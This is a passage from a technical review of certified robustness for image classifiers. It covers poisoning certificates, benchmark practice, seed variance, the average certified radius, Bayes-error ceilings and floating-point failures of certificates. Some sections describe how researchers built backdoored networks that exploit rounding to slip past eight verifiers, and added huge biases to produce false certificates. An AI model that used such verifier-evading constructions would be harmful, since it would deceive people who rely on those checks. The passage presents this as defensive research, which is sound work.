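Suppose 2% of the training images are poisoned and each model trains on a sample of 50 images. The probability that a sample contains no poisoned image is 36%. Without noise, a single poisoned image gives the attacker control of the model in the worst case, so the attacker could control 64% of the votes and overturn even a unanimous vote. Now suppose Gaussian noise with σ = 1 is added and the attacker can move each poisoned image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 1. One poisoned image then shifts the distribution by at most 38%, and two shift it by at most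 52%. Weighting each possible number of poisoned images by its probability gives a total shift of at most about 29%, so a class with 80% of the votes would keep its majority.

The framework computes the limits for sampling, image noise and label noise separately and then combines them, so a new type of attack doesn't need a proof from scratch. On MNIST-17, a two-class set of handwritten digits, it certified over 45% of test images with 2% of the training data poisoned and a trigger in the test image. An earlier method that adds noise without sampling certified nothing useful beyond 0.5% poisoning. But a model that always gave the same answer would be certified on about half of the images, so the result is too weak to use. The experiments required training 10,000 models for each MNIST setting and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

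### Does every new threat need a new certificate?

A common objection to these methods is that each certificate covers only one set of changes, so an attacker can choose a change outside it. A certificate against 32-pixel stickers doesn't cover a 40-pixel sticker, and if RS-Del certifies a file against edits of up to 128 bytes, the certificate doesn't cover a 129-byte edit.

Designers can lengthen the list of patches a certificate covers, but this lowers certified accuracy. A defense designed for a larger patch also covers all smaller ones, but PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet falls to 46.1% for 64-pixel patches and 20.5% for 112-pixel patches. In a test on 500 ImageNet images, certified accuracy fell from 68.2% to 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle covering 1% of the image instead of only a square. It was 45.8% for two separate 1% patches, compared with 63.2% for one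 2% patch.

Covering different kinds of change at once is harder, because certificates for two different defences don't combine into one that covers both. PatchCleanser could cover a sticker together with slight noise on the rest of the image if every doubly masked image had its own noise certificate. The proof would work as before, but each original image would need 666 noise certificates instead of one, and the network would have to be robust to noise with up to a sixth of the image hidden.

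No list of changes covers everything, but that objection applies equally to ℓ∞ balls, which cover few of the changes an attacker would make to a physical object. A patch certificate covers something an attacker can print and stick on a sign. Its value depends on whether the assumed patch size is realistic, which researchers can check more easily than they can justify a limit of 8/255 on every pixel.

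## How should certified and empirical robustness be measured together?

Attacks give an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy and proofs give a lower limit, but the two bracket the true value only if they refer to the same model, perturbation set and inputs. Many published comparisons don't meet these conditions, and tuning, random seeds and the choice of summary score can distort the results further.

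### Sorting the test inputs

An evaluator can get both limits by sorting the test set into four groups:

1. Classify each unmodified input, and count it as misclassified if the answer is wrong.
2. Run several strong attacks on the rest. If any attack finds an allowed change that fools the model, count the input as broken.
3. Run a verifier on the survivors. Count an input as proved if the verifier finds a proof, and as broken if it finds a counterexample.
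4. Count everything left as unresolved.

Suppose a model classifies 820 of 1,000 inputs correctly, 700 of those stay correct under attack, and the verifier proves 640 robust. Then 180 inputs are misclassified, attacks succeed on 120, 640 are proved robust, and 60 are unresolved. True robust accuracy on these inputs is between 64% and 70%. The table shows how more work would narrow that range.

| Evaluation | Broken | Proved | Unresolved | True robust accuracy |
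|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 640 | 60 | 64.0% to 70.0% |
| Stronger attacks break 15 more | 135 | 640 | 45 | 64.0% to 68.5% |
| Longer verification proves 25 more | 120 | 665 | 35 | 66.5% to 70.0% |
| Both | 135 | 665 | 20 | 66.5% to 68.5% |

Only the unresolved inputs can change groups. If a verifier proves an input robust after an attack has already broken it, one of the tools has a bug, so running the verifier on some of the broken inputs is a useful check.

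The range applies only to the inputs tested. With 1,000 inputs, each end has a margin of sampling error of about 3 points, so robust accuracy on new inputs could plausibly be from 61% to 73%. With 10,000 inputs, the margin falls to about 1 point.

### A weak verifier can reverse the ranking

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) built *CTBENCH*, a benchmark that reports clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under attack side by side. They reimplemented six certified training methods and two adversarial ones in one library, corrected errors in how earlier code normalised each batch of images, and tuned every method systematically. They also certified the same CIFAR-10 networks with three verifiers of increasing strength. The table shows four of the methods at 2/255. CROWN-IBP, which is both a training method and a verifier, uses interval bounds for the hidden layers and tighter CROWN bounds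 for the output. MN-BaB is a complete verifier based on branch and bound, run with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Training method | Proved by IBP | Proved by CROWN-IBP | Proved by MN-BaB | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% | 65.56% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

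Switching from the weakest verifier to the strongest exactly reverses the ranking of all six certified training methods. For the MTL-IBP network, this switch alone reduces the unresolved share from 67% to 3%. An evaluator who reported only certified accuracy from the weakest verifier would reject the best network in the table. Reporting accuracy under attack as well would show that the low score might be due to the verifier.

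The choice between two strong verifiers matters much less. Mao and colleagues compared MN-BaB with OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, on a network at 2/255, and the results differed on only 15 of 10,000 images.

A weak empirical baseline can also hide the training gap. At 8/255, ordinary PGD training in the benchmark reached 35.93% accuracy under attack, slightly below the SABR network's 36.11%. EDAC, a stronger adversarial training method, reached 42.48%, over 6 points above SABR. The benchmark's PGD network was probably a weak baseline, because De Palma's PGD-trained teacher had the same kind of architecture and reached 41.62%.

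The benchmark also lists certified accuracy for the adversarially trained networks as roughly zero, because the verifier could not prove robustness on any of the first ten images, whereas the attacks were run on the full test set. With a sample of ten, the true certified accuracy could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A certified training method can produce many pairs of clean and certified accuracy, because its settings, such as the weight on the bounds, trade one for the other. If one paper reports a setting that favours clean accuracy and another reports one that favours certified accuracy, we can't tell from the two results which method is better.

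Kaulen and colleagues therefore compare methods by their Pareto fronts. A method's front contains the combinations of settings that no other combination beats on one accuracy without losing on the other. They tuned all the important settings together, including the learning rate, the training schedule, the training radius and the weight on the bounds. For each method, they ran three searches of 100 trials on each benchmark. After every trial, they used a statistical model to predict both accuracies for untried combinations and selected the one likely to improve the front most.

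Running a complete verifier after every trial would have taken too long, so the searches used fast incomplete bounds and ran α,β-CROWN only on the most promising networks. Because a weak verifier can reverse a ranking, the search may have discarded some networks that branch and bound would have certified well. Among the networks on the fronts, the rank correlation between the fast and the final certified accuracies averaged 0.76, but was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

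The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last column shows one setting from each new front.

| ε | Method | Original paper | CTBench | Retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
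| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% / 33.38% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 54.93% / 34.96% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

The older methods gained a lot from retuning, partly because the search kept some weight on the clean loss, which later work had dropped. They still trail at 2/255, where the combined front of all four methods contains only SABR and MTL-IBP networks. SABR is better for high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP is slightly better for certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, retuning raised MTL-IBP's clean accuracy from 35.97% in CTBench to 39.75%, and its certified accuracy from 27.73% to 30.67%.

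At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front. IBP and CROWN-IBP are best where clean accuracy is high. For example, one IBP network reaches 56.87% clean and 32.83% certified accuracy. Compared with the IBP network in the table, its clean accuracy is 5.9 points higher and its certified accuracy 2.5 points lower. The highest certified accuracy on any of these fronts is 35.74%, less than a point above the original IBP result. The comparison covers only IBP-based methods, so it doesn't include SortNet's 40.39%.

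The searches tuned on the test images, which probably inflates their results. When Kaulen and colleagues instead set aside a fifth of the training images for validation, the fronts were worse everywhere at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Part of the drop may be because the networks had fewer images to train on.

Verification time is easier to reduce. At 2/255, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208 for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. Most of the same settings stayed on the CIFAR-10 Pareto fronts, but TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds. A short limit is suitable for choosing settings but not for final results, because certified accuracy still rises with a longer limit. Cutting the number of trials did more harm, although 50 per search usually gave a good approximation.

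These fronts leave out accuracy under attack, so they can't show whether a setting with low certified accuracy is less robust or only harder to verify. Attacking each network on the front would take much less time than verifying it.

### How much do random seeds matter?

Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so two runs with the same settings produce different networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured the effect by training ten small residual networks to recognize MNIST digits and ten to detect frost in photographs of the Martian surface. Only the seed differed within each group. They stopped training once test accuracy reached 99.4% on MNIST or 84% on the Mars images, then gave α,β-CROWN five minutes for each of 100 test images.

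On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.007, the verifier certified 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across seeds, while clean accuracy varied by only 0.057 points. On the Mars images, the standard deviation was 11.8 points at one radius and between 4.9 and 6.3 at the others. Le and Cao compared these figures with the largest improvements in 11 papers on certified robustness, which ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. None of the papers gave confidence intervals, and Le and Cao call such improvements unconvincing.

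That comparison is unfair to the 11 papers because the ten networks had ordinary training, which does nothing to make them easy to verify. Mao and colleagues found a much smaller spread across three seeds for networks with certified training.

| CIFAR-10 certified accuracy | IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.32 ± 0.68% | 63.62 ± 0.22% | 64.00 ± 0.37% |
| 8/255 | 34.99 ± 0.28% | 34.97 ± 0.62% | 35.23 ± 0.18% |

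The MNIST spread may also come mostly from the verifier. A radius of 0.007 is less than 2/255, and attacks that small probably cause few handwritten digits to be misclassified. If so, the seeds mainly affected how many images the verifier left unresolved, and running attacks as well would have shown this.

Le and Cao also split the 100 images in half to see whether seeds that did well on one half did well on the other. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, but on the Mars images it fell as low as 0.311. With only 100 images, chance alone could produce a spread of up to about 5 points, which may explain much of the Mars result.

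Random seeds still matter for certified training, because the differences between methods are small too. At 8/255, the averages for IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP are within 0.3 points of each other, too close to rank with three seeds. According to Mao and colleagues, earlier papers ran three seeds and reported only the best, which on average adds about 0.85 standard deviations to a method's score. For SABR at 8/255, that would add half a point, about as much as MTL-IBP's originally reported advantage over IBP.

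Kaulen and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it exceeds 0.5 points, the largest standard deviation they saw across three seeds. This threshold is too low for comparing single runs. If two equally good methods each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, their results will differ by more than the threshold almost half the time. Detecting a true difference of 0.5 points with 80% probability would take about 16 runs of each method.

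### Why the average certified radius misleads

Papers on randomized smoothing often summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, counting the radius as zero for misclassified inputs. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 13 papers from leading conferences. Ten of them used a customised model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on this average without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

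The average certified radius rewards extreme confidence on easy inputs. With σ = 1, raising the winning class's share of the vote from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7 to the radius, as much as raising the correct class's share from 0 to 76% on an input the classifier gets wrong. An input contributes nothing while the correct class's share is below 50%, so small improvements below that threshold don't change the average.

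Suppose a test set has two equally common classes. One classifier always gives the same answer, so it is right on half of the inputs with a unanimous vote. Another gives the correct class 90% of the votes on every input. Sun and colleagues calculated the averages for different numbers of noisy copies, with σ = 1 and a failure probability of 0.001:

| Noisy copies | Always the same answer | 90% of votes on every input |
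|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking changes twice. With the usual 100,000 copies, the useless classifier scores about 1.9 and the other about 1.3, although the useless one certifies only half of the inputs at radius 1 and the other certifies all of them.

To test whether the bias matters in practice, Sun and colleagues designed a training method to exploit it. The method drops hard images partway through training, shows the easiest ones more often, and searches for noise that still fools the network on them. On CIFAR-10 it beat the previous best average, set by CAT-RS.

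| Training, σ = 0.5 | Average radius | Clean | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Focus on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The gains at large radii are real, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, but the average does not show a loss of over 9 points in clean accuracy. They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius, whichever noise level achieves it. Each point on such a curve can come from a different classifier, as on a Pareto front, so researchers should state the noise level for each point. Sun and colleagues also recommend publishing the distribution of vote shares from a large sample, so that other researchers can calculate the certified accuracy for a different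 number of copies.

### Does class overlap put a ceiling on robust accuracy?

A target of 100% robust accuracy may be impossible. If a blurred photograph could equally well show a cat or a dog, no classifier can be right more than half the time on such images. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution of inputs and labels. Requiring robustness raises this minimum because a classifier must also give the right answer throughout the perturbation set.

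Suppose each input is a single number, and two equally common classes are spread evenly over the ranges 0 to 10 and 9 to 19, so they overlap between 9 and 10. The best possible classifier switches classes somewhere in the overlap and is right 95% of the time. If an attacker can move each input by up to 1, no input within 1 of the switching point is safe, so the best possible robust accuracy is 85%. If the second class started at 13 instead, a classifier could switch at 11.5 and be robust on every input. The best possible robust accuracy therefore depends on whether the classes are more than twice the attack radius apart.

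In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) proved that spreading each class's distribution over the perturbation set never lowers the Bayes error. They calculated the best possible robust accuracy by excluding inputs too close to the resulting boundary. On a synthetic two-dimensional dataset with a known distribution, this limit was 85.72%, and a network with certified training reached 84.24%. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they estimated a limit of 67.49%, about 2.4 points above AD-CERT's 65.08%, the highest certified accuracy among the training methods covered earlier.

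The CIFAR-10 figure is much less reliable than the synthetic one, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Zhang and Sun estimated it with kernel density estimation, which places a small hump of probability around each known image and adds the humps together. With only a few thousand images per class in 3,072 dimensions, the width of the humps largely determines how much the classes appear to overlap. Zhang and Sun mention the objection that real image classes are well separated. They reply that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, and that human annotators disagree about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. This disagreement shows that some labels are uncertain, but not that a third of the images lie within 2/255 of another class.

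Attack results also suggest that the estimate is too low. The ceiling applies to every classifier and falls as the radius grows, yet the RobustBench leader scores 73.71% under attack at the much larger radius of 8/255. Wu and colleagues' network should keep about 86% accuracy at 2/255. These figures are only upper limits on robust accuracy, so they don't strictly contradict the estimate. But for 67.49% to be correct, Wu and colleagues' network would have to be vulnerable on about 18 of every 100 test images to attacks that AutoAttack missed. A network with a certified accuracy above about 68.5% on the full test set would refute the estimate, even after allowing for sampling error.

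Six networks in Mao and colleagues' benchmark all failed to certify the same 2,350 of the 10,000 test images at 2/255. If their failures were independent, the expected number would be 35. Some images are clearly harder than others, but the overlap may also come from the networks' shared architecture and their reliance on interval bounds in training.

A correct upper limit on robust accuracy would apply to empirical models as much as certified ones, so it couldn't explain the gap between them. The limit would also be higher for random perturbations than for attacks. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) shows that, for random perturbations, the limit depends on class overlap within a much smaller region around each input.

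### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The attacks and the verifier must use the same norm and radius. The other conditions are easier to overlook.

Settings tuned for one network can fail on another, and the result can depend on the code used. When Mao and colleagues trained a five-layer network by IBP with settings tuned for CNN-7, certified accuracy was 92.88% with their own code and 81.81% with an earlier implementation. A comparison of training methods should therefore use the same code and architecture.

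Certified and empirical methods need the same training images, including any generated ones, and the same test inputs. Researchers should choose the settings for both on separate validation images.

The compute limits should cover the number of tuning trials, the training time, the attack steps, the verification time per input and, for smoothing, the number of noisy copies. A short verification limit can favour small networks because verifiers finish checking them sooner.

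**Seeds.** Each method needs the same number of runs, and the report should give the mean and spread instead of the best result.

Fixing the architecture isolates the effect of training, but it would exclude SortNet, whose advantage comes from its unusual neurons. To measure the total gap, researchers should choose architectures separately for certified and empirical methods, within the same limits on data and compute. The first section's comparison between the RobustBench leader and De Palma's student network matches neither data nor compute.

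## Does a certificate still hold, and still protect, in a deployed system?

Certified accuracy describes an idealised network on test inputs with known labels. A deployed network rounds its numbers, which can make it behave differently from the network in the proof. It also receives inputs whose correct labels are unknown, and a certificate that holds may still be for a wrong prediction.

### How rounding can break a proof

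Most verifiers treat a network as a function of exact real numbers. Computers usually store these numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits: 11 in float16, 24 in float32 and 53 in float64. In float32, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. A network's output can therefore depend on the number format and on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware, the software and the number of images in a batch.

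Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that exploit this. They gave a handwritten-digit classifier an extra neuron that computes such a sum, and used the neuron's output to trigger a backdoor that changes the prediction. One of these networks had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, running on a GPU, had an accuracy of 0.11% when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

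In a test of eight verifiers, including MN-BaB and β-CROWN, all eight certified images on a network whose backdoor opened only in a number format that the verifier didn't use. All eight also missed a backdoor that depended on a rare order of additions, although none of the test environments triggered it. Running the verifiers in exact arithmetic would not help, because the proof would still apply to a different network from the one in use.

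If a deployed system always uses the same number format, rounding rule and order of additions, bound propagation can follow that calculation step by step and give valid bounds for it. Szász and colleagues expect any practical solution to need strong assumptions like these, and they don't offer a verifier of their own. Attacks are easier to adapt, because an evaluator can run them on the deployed software and so account for its rounding automatically.

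### False certificates from a verified certifier

Lipschitz certificates overestimate how fast the correct class's lead can fall, and the excess might absorb rounding errors. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested this on a certifier that has a machine-checked proof of correctness and computes in exact fractions. He looked for pairs of nearby inputs that the certifier guaranteed to be in the same class but the running network classified differently. To find them, he used an attack to cross the decision boundary from a test image, then repeatedly halved the distance between a point on each side.

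It found such pairs for all three networks he tried, which classify MNIST digits, Fashion MNIST clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Number format | ℓ2 radii of the false certificates |
|---|---|
| float64 | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| float32 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |

These radii are far below the networks' usual test radii of 0.141 to 0.3. At the usual radii, Murray ran a PGD attack on every certified test image in float32 and found no false certificates. The rounding errors were tiny, and most images had passed the check by a wide margin. Branch and bound may leave a smaller margin, because it can certify an image even if the lead falls almost to zero somewhere in the perturbation set.

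The result changes if an attacker supplies the weights. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and cancelled its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this makes almost no difference, and biases don't affect Lipschitz constants, so the certifier's analysis of the network stays the same. But neighbouring float32 numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding distorts the much smaller signal that the network relies on.

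The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier issued certificates for 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those 9,549, the attack found an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. The same alteration produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of the certificates on that dataset). On this evidence, rounding is mainly a danger when the network comes from an untrusted source.

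### What it costs to allow for rounding

A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix the problem. However close two inputs are, rounding can still move the output by a fixed amount, while a Lipschitz bound shrinks to zero with the distance. Murray therefore subtracts separate allowances for rounding. Let m̂(x) be the lead over one wrong class that the running network computes at x, and L the fastest rate at which the exact lead can fall. The prediction is safe within a distance ε if, for every wrong class,

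m̂(x) − E₀ − Lε − E₁ > 0.

E₀ bounds the rounding error in the lead at x, and E₁ bounds it everywhere in the ball. The proof uses E₀ to bound the exact lead at x from the computed one, L to bound the exact lead at any other point in the ball, and E₁ to bound the computed lead at that point. For example, a computed lead of 0.9 with L = 2 and ε = 0.3 leaves a margin of 0.9 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.3 before rounding error is counted, so the image keeps its certificate if E₀ + E₁ < 0.3.

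The allowances build up layer by layer. Each layer can magnify the error it receives by roughly the layer's spectral norm, and it adds new rounding error that grows with the number and size of its inputs. The bound on this new error holds for any order of additions, which addresses one of the weaknesses that Szász and colleagues exploited. The certifier also checks that no number can exceed the largest value the format can store.

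The corrected certifier rejected every false certificate in Murray's collection and certified nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii. To show how many certificates are lost on ordinary networks in float32, the table gives the share of test inputs certified, whether or not the prediction is correct. HIGGS contains measurements from particle physics, and the two EMNIST sets contain handwritten characters.

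| Data | ℓ2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

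The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but lost only 1.16 points, so network size doesn't explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. The rounding allowance grows with the Euclidean length of the input, while the perturbation allowance grows with ε. The input's length plus ε averages 207 times ε on CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times on the 62-class EMNIST set, so rounding takes up a much larger share of the lead on CIFAR-10.

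For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 and measured how far the float32 values differed. Float64's rounding errors are tiny, so these measurements give a much tighter limit than the worst case. He intends this method for testing before deployment, when evaluators can run the network in any format.

Rounding adds to the verification gap. Attacks showed that at least 33.4% of the CIFAR-10 test images are not robust. With exact arithmetic, 20.5% of images are neither certified nor broken. Allowing for rounding raises this share to 47.7%, and using the measurements lowers it to about 34%. Since the attacks found no false certificates at this radius, most of the increase probably comes from loose rounding bounds rather than real vulnerability.

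In float16, the corrected certifier approved no inputs. Its bounds become useless when the product of the number of inputs to a neuron and the format's relative rounding error reaches 1. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, this product is 1.5 in float16 and 0.0002 in float32. This failure also looks like a limit of the bounds, because the float16 counterexamples lie at radii at least 15 times smaller than the usual ones. But it leaves networks that use 16-bit arithmetic, as LipNeXt does in training, without a guarantee. Murray's certifier also handles only fully connected ReLU networks.

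Certification takes a few milliseconds per input, after a one-off calculation of at most a few minutes for each network, so computing time is not the obstacle. ERAN, the only other public tool Murray knows of for networks of this size, certified almost nothing in its float32 mode on four of the five image networks.

### When does a counterexample refute a proof?

Rounding also makes verifiers harder to compare. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP, the verification competition, accepted counterexamples that exceeded the specification's limits by a small tolerance. Suppose a specification allows inputs up to 0.5, and a network's output is unsafe only for inputs above 0.500001. One tool could correctly prove the network safe while another submitted 0.500002 as a counterexample, and the organisers could have accepted both answers.

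For the 2026 edition, Ladner and colleagues required the submitted input to meet the specification exactly. They ran the network on it with fixed software versions and checked the output:

- If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and refuted any other tool's proof.
- If the output counted as a violation only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earned its points, but other tools' proofs stood.

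The distinction matters because a correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. In the main track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one incorrect result and NeuralSAT had 94, though these counts include missing counterexamples.

The rule makes the verdicts reproducible, but the organisers' run of the network also involves rounding. A counterexample that exists only because of rounding in that run could therefore overrule a proof that is correct in exact arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to supply proofs of safety. Checkable proofs would expose bugs in verifiers, but they would protect a deployed system from rounding only if they described the arithmetic that system actually uses.

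### Certificates for wrong answers

Even with perfect arithmetic, a certificate shows only that a prediction is stable. Cullen and colleagues point out that it measures the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class. Researchers can call this the distance to the nearest adversarial example only because they assume the true class is known.

Their example is a randomised classifier that ignores its input and gives the same class 75% of the votes on average. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula gives every input a certified radius of 0.34, including those the classifier gets wrong.

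An attacked input can also receive a certificate for the wrong label. If an attacker moves a picture of a frog far enough into the region that the model labels "truck", every input within a distance of 0.2 may also get that label, and the system will then certify "truck" at radius 0.2. Adversarial examples often lie near a decision boundary, so a small radius may be a warning sign, but no theorem guarantees that an attacked input will have a small radius.

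Cullen and colleagues worry that people who see the word "guarantee" will neglect other protections, so that certificates provide "more security theater than actual security". They propose several changes:

- Only people with trusted access to the model should see its certificates. From a certified radius, an attacker learns that no smaller change will work and can start searching farther out.
- Researchers should report memory use, computing time and how well the work divides among processors, so that practitioners can choose a method. Smoothing can spread its passes over many GPUs, while bound propagation needs more memory as the network grows.
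- Tests should cover data from real applications and put each radius in context. A radius of 2 may contain no other clean input in one dataset and many in another.
- Research should start from how organisations manage risk, including what a human reviewer or a later step in the system does with a certificate. It should also produce open, carefully checked code.

Secrecy is the least convincing of these proposals because it doesn't strengthen the guarantee within the radius, it hides useful information from honest users, and anyone with the model's weights can compute the certificates themselves. The case for checked code is stronger. Cullen and colleagues cite work on differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about personal data, where researchers studied floating-point flaws much like those above because they were paying attention to practical use.

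They also accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but answer that overconfidence could cancel the benefit. Whether it does depends on how people respond to certificates. Their argument is based on how researchers present certificates and on a comparison with differential privacy, not on a study of people who deploy certified models.

### Does certified accuracy solve the problem?

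Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, so a classifier that always predicts the same class would score only 10% on CIFAR-10. Murray reports both the share of inputs certified and the share both certified and correct. The table uses his results that include rounding but not the extra measurements.

| Data | Clean accuracy | Certified | Certified and correct | Share of certificates on wrong answers |
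|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.40% | 95.50% | 95.17% | 0.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 89.10% | 82.16% | 78.47% | 4.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.74% | 18.90% | 16.96% | 10.3% |
| HIGGS | 71.91% | 76.76% | 59.13% | 23.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 83.07% | 85.01% | 74.54% | 12.3% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 83.59% | 74.06% | 68.33% | 7.7% |

On HIGGS, the network certifies more inputs than it classifies correctly, and almost a quarter of its certified predictions are wrong. Certified accuracy excludes those predictions, so the reply holds when researchers compare models, which is mostly how they use the figure.

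Certified accuracy can't be measured at deployment because new inputs have no labels. The deployer can see which inputs have certificates (76.76% of the test inputs) but not which are also classified correctly (59.13% of the test inputs). The test results suggest that a certified HIGGS prediction is right about 77% of the time, but only for unaltered inputs that resemble the test data.

An attacker who changes each input by no more than ε can still make certified answers less reliable. They cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one certified at radius ε, because the certificate would also cover the original input, which would then have the same wrong label. But they can move an input that the model already misclassifies away from the decision boundary until the wrong answer gains a certificate.

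### What one certificate allows a deployer to conclude

Suppose a system receives an image, labels it "truck" and issues a certificate with a radius of 0.5 that allows for the system's actual arithmetic. The system would then give the same label to every image within 0.5 of the one it received. If attackers cannot change an image by more than 0.5, the original image is within that radius, so the system would have labelled it "truck" too, and any attack did not change the label.

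The deployer cannot conclude that the image shows a truck or that nobody altered it. If an attacker could have changed the image by 0.8, the original may lie outside the ball, and the system might have labelled it "frog". A sticker or a rotation can also move an image far outside the ball.

Cullen and colleagues argue that a missing certificate is the only reliable information a deployer can act on. That goes too far if the deployer knows a limit on the attacker's changes, because a certificate covering changes up to that limit shows that the attacker did not change the answer. A certificate may also be missing only because the bounds are too loose, but it is still reasonable to send that input to a person, as a model that can abstain would do. To learn how often certified answers are wrong in practice, the deployer has to check a sample of the inputs the system actually receives.
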